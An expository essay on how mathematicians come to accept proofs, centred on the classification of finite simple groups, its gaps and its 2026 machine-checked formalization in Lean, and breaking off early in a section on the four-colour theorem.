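# Mathematics that even specialists cannot share, from enormous proofs to the abc dispute

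## How a mathematical proof comes to be accepted

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, step by step, from statements that mathematicians already accept. Anyone with the right training should be able to follow it and reach the same verdict as its author. This usually works, and open disputes over correctness are rare. But since the 1970s specialists have had to deal with proofs too long for one person to read, proofs that rest on calculations only a computer could do, and a theory, Shinichi Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory, that few number theorists say they can follow. In 2026 AI systems produced proofs that nobody could yet explain.

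These cases may matter outside mathematics because an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, might come to use concepts that human experts cannot follow. Mathematics has a documented record of experts failing to understand one another's concepts. Judging that record requires knowing roughly how mathematicians normally come to accept a proof.

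### Published proofs and formal proofs

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes fits in a few lines. Take any finite list of primes p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, multiply them together and add 1, and call the result N. Some prime q divides N. If q were on the list, it would also divide the product, so it would divide the difference between N and the product, which is 1. No prime divides 1. So q is missing from the list, and no finite list of primes is complete. (N itself need not be prime: 2·3·5·7·11·13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59·509.)

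A reader with school algebra will accept this proof and fill in several steps without noticing. One is that some prime divides N, which holds because every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. That fact needs its own proof, by induction. A whole number above 1 is either prime or the product of two smaller factors above 1, and one may assume that those smaller factors already have prime factors. Another step is that q divides the difference between N and the product. Since q divides both, N = q·k and the product equals q·m for some whole numbers k and m. Subtracting gives 1 = q·(k − m), which forces q to be 1, and 1 is not a prime. This calculation uses the distributive law, which itself has a proof from the axioms of arithmetic.

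A *formal proof* states every step in a fixed symbolic language and justifies it by a rule of logic, so that a computer can check it. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) quotes the mathematician Thomas Hales as saying that such a proof never appeals to intuition, "even if the translation from intuition to logic is routine".

Writing a proof out in full also requires choices that the short version leaves open. One common formal version proves that for every number n there is a prime larger than n by taking the smallest divisor above 1 of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This applies Euclid's idea to different objects. The philosopher Fenner Tanswell objects that if one informal proof has many formal counterparts, it is odd to treat it as shorthand for any particular one.

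Journals print informal proofs, mainly because formal ones are so long. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) cites an estimate that a formal demonstration of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about two thousand pages, even assuming set theory and elementary analysis. Software has since made formal proofs practical for a good deal of mathematics, but journals still print informal ones.

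Many philosophers hold that an informal proof is correct if and only if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, call this the Standard View and argue that it gets the explanation backwards. Logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already found good, they argue, so the success in formalizing good proofs is an achievement of logic and does not explain why the proofs were worth having. Even so, they do not think anyone could produce a widely accepted proof that no formal system can capture. There is thus little dispute that a correct proof could be formalized. Since mathematicians seldom formalize their proofs, it is harder to explain where their confidence in them comes from.

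### The route to acceptance

As De Millo and colleagues describe it, a mathematician with a new proof "runs out into the hall and looks for someone to listen". If friends find the proof dull or unbelievable, a wise mathematician reconsiders it. Otherwise, the mathematician presents it at a seminar, circulates a draft, and sends a polished version to a journal. The draft now usually appears on the preprint server arXiv before any referee has seen it.

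A proof takes longer to communicate in print than in conversation. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston estimated that explaining a significant theorem takes minutes with a colleague in the same subfield and an hour with an audience from that subfield, while the written version is a paper of 15 or 20 pages that takes readers hours or days. In conversation people can draw, gesture and interrupt, but readers of a paper have only symbols and logic, which they have to translate back into ideas.

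Referees typically check the places where a proof is likely to fail, and anything that looks suspicious, though outsiders tend to imagine that they check everything line by line. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen 2024) draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers, and on more than a hundred referee reports and related letters. A paper often has one referee. The most prestigious journals first ask several experts for a quick opinion on whether the result matters, and only then ask someone to check it. Referees rarely catch a plain mistake. More often they find a passage they cannot follow and ask the author to fill it in. Almost all the interviewees held the author primarily responsible for correctness.

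Granville has spent weeks refereeing a single 104-page paper without checking every detail. He defends this habit on the grounds that an expert has seen the standard parts many times and does better to concentrate on what is new. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson, quoted at length in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010), is much more critical and thinks that most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed at all. When Geist and colleagues surveyed 13 editors, only about half expected a referee to check all the details of a proof. One of Greiffenhagen's informants said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty". The survey sample is tiny, and most of this evidence is people's own account of what they do, but none of it describes a system that certifies proofs.

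Much of the remaining certainty comes from use. By Granville's account, errors in big results usually surface when somebody applies the result and deduces something false or too good to be true. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced that gaps between neighbouring primes are infinitely often smaller than any fixed fraction of the average gap, however small the fraction. They had only sketched some technical lemmas, but these resembled known ones, and experts believed the result. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan built on it and found themselves proving that infinitely many gaps between primes are at most 16, which is startlingly close to the twin prime conjecture, where the gap is 2. They traced their steps back and found a counterexample to one of the lemmas. (Goldston and Yıldırım later found a correct version with János Pintz.)

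Mathematicians can also use a result for a long time before anyone finds a fault in its proof. In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, De Toffoli (2021) describes a lemma in topology that Max Dehn published in 1910. Other mathematicians used it to prove many results. Hellmuth Kneser found a significant gap in Dehn's argument in 1929, and a proof of the lemma appeared only in 1957.

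Mathematicians routinely cite results they have not checked. Thurston learned as a graduate student, with some suspicion, that he could quote a known theorem without reading the full paper behind it. Geist and colleagues give Frederick Almgren's 1,728-page proof of a fundamental theorem about minimal surfaces as an extreme case. Hales wrote that he would be very fortunate to work through it in a year, and asked whether the reputations of the author and editors were reason enough to cite it. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge testimony. A theorem taken from the literature is only as reliable as the refereeing of its own paper, of the papers it relies on, and so on down the chain.

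The number of people who accept a proof is weak evidence that it is correct. De Toffoli points out that people who accept it on an expert's word add nothing to the case for it, and that those who check it are seldom independent of one another.

### Whether conviction can make a proof correct

De Millo and colleagues, all computer scientists, argued that a proof is a message. People who believe it restate it in their own terms, find other proofs of the same theorem (more than fifty exist for the law of quadratic reciprocity), generalize it, and apply it in other fields, and confidence grows with each of these. They concluded that program verification was "bound to fail" because a formal verification of a computer program is too long and dull for any of this to happen, so people can only believe it blindly or not at all.

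Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, once announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and although each group had a strong motive to find a mistake in the other's work, neither could find one. Then a third group obtained another proof, which agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider its own proof.

The story shows how opinion settled, but also why correctness cannot rest on opinion. At least one of the two results was false from the day its authors announced it, whoever believed it, and the third proof changed only the evidence. De Millo and colleagues partly concede this when they write that a community that finally holds a theorem to be true also holds that formal logic could in principle demonstrate it. If so, the social process explains why people are confident that a theorem is correct, but does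 not make it correct. The claim that machine checking could never produce confidence is then a forecast about people and software, which the nature of proof does not guarantee. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who replied in a *Letter to the Editor*, thought their observations excellent but their conclusions about program verification wrong.

Thurston's essay is gentler and has lasted better. It was also a defence against a 1993 proposal by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that mathematicians label speculative work and keep it apart from rigorous work. One of their examples was Thurston's geometry of three-dimensional spaces. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget this context. Thurston replied that mathematical knowledge exists in the minds and habits of the people working on a topic, and that documents support it but are "not really primary".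 He added that some published theorems were generally known to be false, and that some things everyone knew had no written source.

He drew his evidence from his own career. In the theory of foliations, which studies ways of dividing a space into layers, he proved dramatic theorems quickly and wrote them up in the usual forbidding style for readers who shared his background. Few people had that background, and within a couple of years they were advising each other to stay out of the field. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he instead mailed about 1,200 people notes that explained his ways of thinking. Even so, seminars reported spending three weeks on a single section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand. Other parts were easier for the analysts than the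 topologists, and for many parts nobody in the room had the background. The field that grew up afterwards did well, and he was glad to have avoided presenting "an unassailable and hard-to-learn theory with no practitioners".

Jaffe and Quinn, in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, admired Thurston's essay but complained that it avoided reliability and the written record. They had a point, because a community can share a way of thinking and still be wrong. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a psychiatrist's history of proof-checking, gives the example of the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which between the 1880s and the 1930s produced deep theorems on unsound foundations, along with some false claims. Others had to rebuild the subject. Knowledge kept only in people's heads can also disappear, and Thurston himself doubted that many people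 in 1994 still understood the theory of foliations as it had stood in his day. Still, he never held that agreement makes a theorem true. He didn't want standards weakened, and he expected software for formal proofs to become an ordinary tool. His essay is most convincing on how ideas spread. Its case for trusting them relies on the community's ability to spot flaws, which the Italian example suggests can fail for decades.

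De Toffoli tries to accommodate both sides in one definition. She defines a proof as a correct deductive argument from accepted premises that is also *shareable*, meaning that people with suitable training could grasp its content and supposed correctness from a presentation of it, even one that omits steps. A group may grasp the proof in parts, so no one person has to grasp all of it. She calls the arguments mathematicians have at any given moment simil-proofs, which look like proofs to the relevant experts but may turn out not to be. Dehn had a simil-proof of his lemma, and he was justified in believing the lemma until the argument was found to be faulty.

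Sharing matters to her because it lets people find errors. She imagines Gianna, a mathematician with an extremely reliable sense of which statements are true but no arguments to offer. Gianna may be more accurate than all her colleagues, but when she makes a mistake, nobody can find where she went wrong.

De Toffoli's definition makes correctness a separate condition, so it does not make truth depend on who is convinced. But whether an argument counts as a proof still depends on human ability. She describes extraterrestrials for whom the inference from the axioms to Fermat's Last Theorem is one easy step. If that inference is valid, it establishes the theorem, and her definition excludes it as a proof only because human minds are limited. She can probably accept this, since she set out to describe proof for human beings. The word "could" causes more trouble in practice, because she allows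 that for some proofs only the author may yet have the training to judge them. When experts say they cannot follow an argument, the definition therefore does not help determine whether the argument has a gap or the experts need to learn more.

### Verification and understanding

It helps to separate *verification*, which is knowing that a proof is correct, from *understanding*, which is being able to explain why it works and to reuse its ideas. A good referee of an ordinary paper gets some of each from the same reading, which is perhaps why people seldom distinguish them.

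A reader can verify a proof without understanding it, and the reverse is also possible. Someone who checks each line but never sees the plan has verified the proof, but the French group of mathematicians who wrote as Bourbaki held that such a reader has not understood it. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he announced in 1993, is an example of the reverse. Thurston wrote that October that experts had quickly come to believe the proof because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The details contained a serious gap, which Wiles took another year to repair with Richard Taylor's help. The experts had understood a plan that still worked after one step failed, but they had not verified the proof.

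Opinions differ on how much verification is worth without understanding. Weatherall and Wolfson say that a proof no human can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are doing. That seems too strong, and they also allow that knowing a theorem is true can help to prove others. Thurston, too, accepted that people sometimes want a validated result just to quote it, though the result alone does not give them a method for the next problem.

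Mathematicians can fail to share a proof because of its length, its use of computation or its unfamiliar concepts. Readers can divide a long proof among themselves, but each must then trust the others about the rest, and perhaps nobody understands the overall plan. When a computer carries out some steps in place of human readers, the proof is no longer surveyable, that is, a competent person can no longer go through and check all of it.

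Unfamiliar concepts make a proof hard to assess even when it is of modest length and involves no computer. The algebraic geometer Yuri Manin, quoted by Weatherall and Wolfson, observed that mathematicians are more troubled when they wonder what an author means than when they can't quite see whether it is correct. In an interview printed by Geist and colleagues, a mathematician describes refereeing a famous colleague's paper, finding it plausible but not being sure it was true, and then wondering "is this because I don't have enough knowledge?" It can take years of study to answer that question, and the proof may turn out to be wrong.

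## The classification of finite simple groups, 1955 to today

The longest proof that people have written by hand comes from group theory, the mathematical study of symmetry, and shows that a certain list of groups is complete. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to it in hundreds of journal articles, and estimates of its length run from 5,000 to 15,000 pages. Ronald Solomon, who worked on it for his whole career, told the journalist Stephen Ornes for a 2015 article in Scientific American, "I don't know that anyone has read everything." A trained group theorist could follow any one part, but for decades much of the knowledge needed to connect the parts was held only by the people who had done the work.

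### Groups and simple groups

A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing one after another gives a rotation from the same 24, and each has one that undoes it. These rotations form a *group*, which is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation must be associative, so that (ab)c = a(bc). One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse. The *order* of a group is its number of elements.

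A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. A subgroup N is *normal* if gng⁻¹ lies in N for every n in N and every g in the whole group. One can think of gng⁻¹ as the same kind of move as n, seen from a different position. The half-turns of the cube about its three face-to-face axes, together with the identity, form a normal subgroup of order 4, because turning the cube only rearranges those axes. The four turns about the vertical axis also form a subgroup, but it is not normal, because tipping the cube on its side makes the vertical axis horizontal.

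A normal subgroup N splits a group G into two smaller groups, N itself and the quotient G/N. The quotient comes from treating two elements of G as equal when they differ by an element of N. A *simple group* is a group with more than one element whose only normal subgroups are the whole group and the trivial one, so it cannot be split this way. By the Jordan–Hölder theorem, splitting a finite group as far as possible always gives the same simple pieces, however the splits are chosen. The rotation group of the cube, for example, breaks into pieces of orders 2, 2, 2 and 3.

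The smallest simple group apart from those of prime order is A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects (those that an even number of swaps can produce). It has 60 elements and the same structure as the rotation group of a regular dodecahedron. Besides the identity, the dodecahedron has 15 half-turns about axes through the midpoints of opposite edges, 20 third-turns about axes through opposite corners, and 24 turns about axes through the centers of opposite faces, 12 of them by 72° and 12 by 144°. Together with the identity, these sets of rotations form the group's *conjugacy classes*, of sizes 1, 12, 12, 15 and 20. The class of an element n consists of all the elements gng⁻¹, where g is any element of the group.

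A normal subgroup that contains an element also contains that element's whole conjugacy class, so the subgroup's order is a sum of some of these class sizes, always including the 1. The order of a subgroup also has to divide the order of the group, so a normal subgroup smaller than A₅ itself has at most 30 elements. The possible sums up to 30 are 1, 13, 16, 21, 25 and 28. Of these, only 1 divides 60, the order of A₅, so A₅ is simple.

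Simple groups are often compared to prime numbers, but while a set of primes has only one product, the same simple groups can combine to form many different groups. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, a 2018 progress report, Solomon notes that there are billions of groups of order 1,024, all made up of ten copies of the simple group of order 2. Listing the simple groups therefore falls far short of listing all finite groups.

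### What the theorem states

Up to a relabelling of its elements, every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a cyclic group of prime order;
- an alternating group Aₙ, the even permutations of n objects, with n at least 5;
- a member of one of sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type;
- one of 26 *sporadic* groups, which belong to no infinite family.

The cyclic group of order p consists of the rotations of a regular polygon with p sides. Most finite simple groups are of Lie type, and the easiest of these to understand are groups of matrices. The group PSL(n, q) consists of all n × n matrices of determinant 1 with entries from a finite field of q elements (a finite number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide), where two matrices count as equal if one is a multiple of the other. It is simple except in two small cases with n = 2. PSL(2, 7), with 168 elements,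 is the next smallest non-cyclic simple group after A₅.

Émile Mathieu found the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and the smallest of them has 7,920 elements. Zvonimir Janko found the next in 1965. Solomon (1995), in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, calls what followed a "great gold rush", with twenty-one new groups by 1974. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess predicted it in 1973, and Griess constructed it in 1980. (Some authors count the Tits group, a borderline member of a Lie-type family, as a 27th sporadic group.)

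Proving that the list is complete was much harder than finding the groups on it. Anyone can inspect a known group such as A₅ directly, but to prove completeness, group theorists had to reason about hypothetical simple groups outside the list and show that none exist.

### Involutions and the odd-order theorem

The method that eventually worked starts from *involutions*, which are elements other than the identity that give the identity when applied twice, such as a half-turn. The *centralizer* of an element is the subgroup of all elements that commute with it. In his address to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1954, Richard Brauer proposed identifying simple groups from the centralizers of their involutions. The next year, Brauer and K. A. Fowler made this plausible by publishing a proof that, for any given centralizer, only finitely many finite simple groups contain an involution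 with that centralizer.

The proof works by counting pairs of involutions. Let G be a non-cyclic simple group with g elements, and let t be an involution whose centralizer has n elements. Then t has k = g/n conjugates, all of them involutions. Take two of these, u and v, and let x = uv. Since u and v are their own inverses, uxu = vu = x⁻¹, so conjugating x by u gives its inverse. For any x, the number of elements of G that invert x in this way is either 0 or |C(x)|, the size of the centralizer of x, so at most |C(x)| pairs (u, v) have product x.

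There are k² pairs, and the k pairs with u = v produce the identity. The other k² − k pairs produce at most g − 1 different values of x, so some x other than the identity has a centralizer with at least (k² − k)/(g − 1) elements, which is more than g/(2n²). Fewer than 2n² shifted copies of C(x) therefore fill G. The elements of G permute these copies, and because G is simple, no two elements permute them in the same way. So G has fewer than (2n²)! elements, and there are only finitely many groups that small.

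The bound is very loose. In A₅ the centralizer of an involution has 4 elements, which gives a limit of 32!, or about 10³⁵, for a group of order 60. In practice a centralizer usually leaves only a few candidates. In the 1960s Dieter Held studied a centralizer from the Mathieu group M₂₄ and found that it allowed three groups: M₂₄, a group of 5 × 5 matrices, and a previously unknown sporadic group.

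This approach only works for groups that have involutions, which are the groups of even order. In 1911 William Burnside suggested that the only simple groups of odd order are cyclic. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved this in 1963 in *Solvability of groups of odd order* (*Pacific Journal of Mathematics*, volume 13, pages 775 to 1029). The paper is 255 pages long, though its theorem can be stated in one line: every finite group of odd order is *solvable*, meaning that all its simple pieces are cyclic of prime order.

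Feit and Thompson argued by contradiction, building on earlier work that settled cases with simpler centralizers. They supposed that the theorem was false and took the smallest group that violated it. Such a group would be simple and non-cyclic, and all its smaller subgroups would be solvable. From this they worked out in detail how its largest subgroups would have to overlap. They then ruled out most of the possible arrangements with character theory, which represents group elements as matrices and studies the sums of their diagonal entries. One arrangement survived, and a long calculation with equations between the group's elements finally showed that it was impossible too. (A team later checked the whole proof by computer.)

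### Gorenstein's programme and its cases

In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan for proving the whole theorem. Solomon recalls that most mathematicians then expected the work to continue past the end of the century. Four years later the proof seemed nearly complete, and Gorenstein gave much of the credit to Michael Aschbacher's methods and pace.

The plan is again to take a smallest counterexample, this time a simple group G missing from the list. Any simple group inside G is smaller than G and therefore on the list. The task is to show that G resembles a known group so closely that it must be one. The method depends on which kind of known group G resembles.

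Suppose G is like a group of matrices over a field with an odd number of elements. A typical involution t leaves some directions alone and reverses the others. A matrix that commutes with t cannot mix the two sets of directions, so it consists of two separate blocks. The centralizer of t thus contains two smaller matrix groups of the same kind as G. Group theorists call such pieces *components* and can reconstruct G from them.

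Over a field with an even number of elements this fails, because there 1 = −1 and no involution can reverse anything. Centralizers of involutions in these groups have no components. One can look instead at elements of odd prime order. For example, an element of order 3 acting on six dimensions may split them into three planes, and its centralizer then has three components. But some groups don't have enough room for this. Thompson measured the room with a number e(G), the largest r for which G has r independent commuting elements of the same odd prime order inside a *2-local* subgroup. A 2-local subgroup consists of all elements that preserve some chosen subgroup of order 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of 2.

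Solomon describes the result as a box with four compartments. In rough terms they are:

| | Odd type | Even type |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | The only components in centralizers of involutions are groups of 2 × 2 matrices over odd fields | e(G) is at most 2; these are the *quasithin* groups |
| **Large** | Centralizers of involutions have larger components | e(G) is at least 3, so elements of odd order can do the work |

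In practice the boundaries are much messier. The definitions can't use matrices or fields, because all we know about G is that it is simple, and the alternating and sporadic groups have to fit somewhere too. In the rewritten version of the proof, the odd column ends in one theorem, under which G can be an alternating group, a group of Lie type over a field of odd order, or one of six sporadic groups.

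### The quasithin gap

Aschbacher wrote in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, an article from soon after the proof's completion, that the classification was complete "sometime during the summer of 1980". As far as he could reconstruct, Solomon had supplied the last piece. At least a thousand pages had yet to appear in print. In 1981, Gorenstein declared the proof finished.

Some of those pages were never published, including Geoffrey Mason's classification of the quasithin groups, which he had announced in about 1980. A few people had copies of his manuscript, which was about 800 pages long. In *Quasithin Groups*, an abstract from the 1990s, Aschbacher explained that Mason had distributed it slowly, section by section, and that people had only recently realized it was incomplete. The manuscript stopped before the end of the problem, and lemmas seemed to be missing from the part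 it did cover. Aschbacher had written up the ending on the assumption that Mason's stated results were correct. He believed that Mason could turn the manuscript into a proof with enough work, but Mason had moved on to another subject and had no interest in doing so.

In January 1996 Aschbacher and Stephen Smith started again with a more general version of the problem, and described their progress in *Quasithin Groups* (1998). Solomon wrote in 2001 that their proof would probably come out that year or the next. The number theorist Serge Lang telephoned to tell him off, because in Lang's view one can never say a theorem will be proved until it is. The proof came out in 2004, in two volumes totaling 1,221 pages.

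For more than twenty years, mathematicians cited a theorem that had no complete proof. The usual checks had little chance of catching an error because no referee saw Mason's manuscript, few people owned a copy, and everybody expected the result. Aschbacher (2004) reported in *The Status of the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* that other gaps had come to light over the same period and that mathematicians had closed most of them quickly.

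Another gap turned up later. A simple group can have *covers*, larger groups that reduce to it after dividing out the elements that commute with everything, and a number called the Schur multiplier limits their size. A miscalculation of this number for the Mathieu group M₂₂ had caused the proof to omit groups in which the centralizer of an involution has a certain cover of M₂₂ as a component. Koichiro Harada and Solomon dealt with this case in 2008. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormaTheoria*, cite this gap and the quasithin problem as evidence of how hard it is to verify an argument spread over so many sources.

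### Writing the proof again

Soon after declaring the proof finished, Gorenstein saw how disorganized it was and persuaded Richard Lyons to help him write it all out in one place. It was scattered across hundreds of articles, each in its author's own style, and some cited papers that had never been published. In 1982 they recruited Solomon. They planned to base their *second-generation proof* on a short, explicit list of background results and expected it to take 3,000 to 4,000 pages.

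The new proof keeps the old strategy but moves some of the boundaries between cases so that the pieces fit together better. It takes the quasithin classification from Aschbacher and Smith. It cannot assume the full classification, which is sometimes awkward. In the 2018 report, Solomon describes a statement about groups with an abelian Sylow subgroup that would help with e(G) = 3, the hardest case then remaining. The statement follows from a known theorem, but the proof of that theorem relies on the full classification.

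Gorenstein died in 1992, the day after discussing the proof with Lyons three times. The first six volumes appeared between 1994 and 2005, volumes 7 and 8 in 2018, the ninth in 2021 and the tenth in 2023. In 2018 Solomon planned to finish twelve volumes by 2023, the sixtieth anniversary of the odd-order theorem. One of the volumes still due in 2018 was to contain Gernot Stroth's 600-page treatment of a single type of subgroup. In *Highlights from the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2023), the abstract of a talk at Texas State University, Solomon calls the 2004 version only a "first draft".

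Aschbacher was 71, Lyons 70, Smith 67 and Solomon 66 when Ornes interviewed them, and Ornes suggested that they might be the only people alive who understood the proof. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith said. In 2005 the mathematician E. Brian Davies had written that the proof, as then planned, "would not be comprehensible to any single individual". In response, the four wrote a 350-page outline, published in 2011. The four struggled to recruit successors because many younger mathematicians saw the theorem as finished. Inna Capdeboscq, who became a co-author of the later volumes, was one of the few who joined.

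In *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (2012), the historian Alma Steingart explains why a proof in print could still be at risk. Group theorists passed on their techniques in conversation and from teacher to student, and their papers were a kind of shorthand for arguments they had already settled among themselves. Such know-how, which experts share in person but leave out of their papers, is called *tacit knowledge*. Steingart argues that from the 1980s the classification faced "uninvention". The papers would stay in the library, but as the group theorists died or retired, nobody would know which ones to look for or how to piece them together. Steingart takes the term from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who had argued in 1995 that the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if the designers left no successors.

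The quasithin episode supports Steingart up to a point. Mason had written a manuscript, and Aschbacher thought Mason could have completed it. But once Mason had lost interest, two leading specialists judged it better to start over, and the work took them eight years. They succeeded without Mason's know-how because they had their own. Nobody can say whether a generation trained in other ways could have done it from the papers alone.

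### The machine-checked proof of October 2026

That question became less pressing in 2026, when AI systems began to turn the old papers into formal proofs. In 2018 even the statement of the theorem had not been written in Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs). When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked online what people most wanted to see defined in Lean, the most popular answer was this theorem's statement. Hales (2018), in *On the statement of the classification of finite simple groups*, took that exchange as the starting point for a talk.

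Nie and colleagues reached the first large milestone in August 2026. In about seven months, their AI-assisted system produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean that cover the odd-order theorem and extend to the Bender–Suzuki theorem, an important later step. As one would expect from Steingart's account, much of the difficulty came from the sources, which left dependencies unstated, used one name for different objects, and switched between definitions without notice. The following month, in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) constructed eight of the infinite families and fifteen sporadic groups but did not try to show that the list is complete.

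On 26 October the company Axiom released a formal proof of the whole theorem. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the code follows the first-generation proof. Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each step, has checked all of it.

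Most of the errors found in the published papers were small, such as misprints or missing hypotheses. Thirty-four were more serious, and the worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, Cook (2026) defines a group G as *unbalanced* if it has an involution t, with centralizer C(t), such that O(C(t)) does not lie inside O(G). Here O(G) is the largest normal subgroup of G of odd order. A₅ is balanced because its involutions have centralizers of order 4, whose only odd-order subgroup is trivial. A₇ is unbalanced because O(A₇) is trivial, but the permutation that swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 has a centralizer in which the rotations of 5, 6 and 7 form a normal subgroup of order 3. Such odd-order subgroups make it harder to identify the components of a centralizer, so the proof depends on knowing exactly which groups produce them.

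The accepted proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, published in 1986, relied on a false assertion, though the theorem is true. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese press report, identifies the author as Walter and the counterexample as PSL(2, 49). Axiom replaced the faulty argument with a new result, which Huxiu says it proved with Lyons and Solomon, building on Solomon's work from 1976. So Lyons and Solomon, two of the four people in Ornes's article, were still able to help when the mistake surfaced forty years after publication.

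Lean has checked the theorem only as the code states it. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (12 November 2026), Buzzard points out that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully, and considered the proof's success the best evidence that they are right. That success is good evidence against one kind of mistake, because if the code described the wrong group in place of the Monster, the real Monster would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. A definition that let in too many groups would be harder to notice, because a longer list is easier to prove complete. A few specialists could feasibly read the 5,600 lines, but not the original proof or the other 43 million lines.

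### Whether a community can know what no member knows

Before October 2026, no individual had checked the proof, and it had a gap. Mathematicians still said they knew the theorem. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, the philosophers Habgood-Coote and Tanswell ask who knew it. They treat knowledge as correct belief with adequate support and nothing that defeats that support, and they distinguish several ways to have it. A person may know that a theorem is correct, perhaps because an expert said so. A person may also know the proof, by understanding its overall structure and being able to carry out most of the steps, or know the theorem from having gone through the proof correctly.

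Thousands of mathematicians know that the classification is correct, but nearly all of them are relying on what others have told them. In 2015 perhaps four people understood the overall structure of the proof, and it seems nobody had gone through all of it. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that any good account of the theorem's standing has to be "essentially and ineliminably social".

One could object that Solomon, for instance, knew the theorem in an ordinary way, by checking some parts and trusting colleagues about the others. That may be true, and it avoids the odd idea of a community with a mind of its own. But a chain of testimony normally leads back to someone who has worked through the proof, and here it leads back to a division of labour. Each person's confidence depends on how well that division of labour worked, which gives Habgood-Coote and Tanswell most of the support they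 need for their argument.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran requires that if someone found a counterexample to a theorem, one could trace it through the proof to the step that fails. If somebody had constructed a 27th sporadic group, no single reader could have followed it through 15,000 pages, but the specialists together could have worked out which case it belonged to and asked whoever knew that case. If Steingart's uninvention had continued until no specialists were left, the proof would have stopped meeting Easwaran's condition, even though its text had not changed.

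The errors are harder to reconcile with the idea of group knowledge. If knowledge from a proof requires every step to be right, the community did not know the theorem in 1985, when the quasithin case was open, or in 2010, when the Unbalanced Group Theorem rested on a false assertion. Aschbacher argued in 2005 that the proof almost certainly contained an error, but that almost any particular error would be easy to fix, so the theorem was very probably true. The quasithin case was not easy to fix, but his estimate has otherwise held up well, and the 34 corrections of 2026 are the best test it has had. This suggests that the community had a true belief, good methods and the ability to repair a faulty step. That was enough to work with, but it is less than knowledge from a proof as Habgood-Coote and Tanswell define it.

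Mathematicians did use the classification. Aschbacher explains that to answer a question about all finite groups, one tries to reduce it to a question about simple groups and then goes through the list. By 2004 mathematicians had used this method to settle virtually every major problem in finite group theory that had been open before 1980. Two papers from 2026 show how routine it has become. *Finite groups that are the product of every pair of non-conjugate maximal subgroups are soluble* (2026) cites the classification in a line and then deals with the alternating groups, each Lie-type family and the sporadic groups in turn. Zhang (2026), in *A proof of the Galt–Tyutyanov conjecture on Skiba's question*, completes a new test for whether a finite group is simple. Others had already dealt with the alternating, sporadic and exceptional groups, so Zhang only had to treat the remaining matrix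 groups.

Nobody needs to understand the proof of the classification to use the theorem. Daily use preserves knowledge of the statement and a great deal of knowledge about the groups on the list, but it does not preserve the know-how that Steingart was concerned about. Solomon complained to Ornes that most people treat the theorem as a "black box".

Constant use of the theorem is not strong evidence that the list is complete, either. Granville and Soundararajan discovered the error about gaps between primes because it led them to a conclusion that was too good to be true. A simple group missing from the classification would probably not lead to a suspicious result, because everyone who applies the theorem checks only that their claim holds for each group on the list. Mathematicians would find the missing group only if someone happened to construct it. People have occasionally announced new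 simple groups since 1981, but none of those claims has held up.

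## Proofs that rest on long computer calculations, 1976 to 2018

Every argument in the classification of finite simple groups had at least one human reader, if only its author. In June 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof with steps that nobody had read. It settled a question that Francis Guthrie had raised in 1852 while colouring a map of the counties of England. Are four colours always enough to give different colours to any two countries that share a stretch of border? (Touching at a point doesn't count, and each country must be in one piece.)

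### Kempe's argument and its mistake

If the sea around the map counts as a country and exactly three countries meet at every corner, which is the hardest case, Euler's formula implies that a map of n countries has 3n − 6 borders. Each border makes two countries neighbours, so the numbers of neighbours add up to 6n − 12, an average of less than six per country. At least one country therefore has five or fewer neighbours.

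Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. If a country X had three neighbours or fewer, one could remove X, colour the smaller map with four colours, put X back and give it a colour that none of its neighbours has. The map would then need only four colours, so every country on it must have at least four neighbours.

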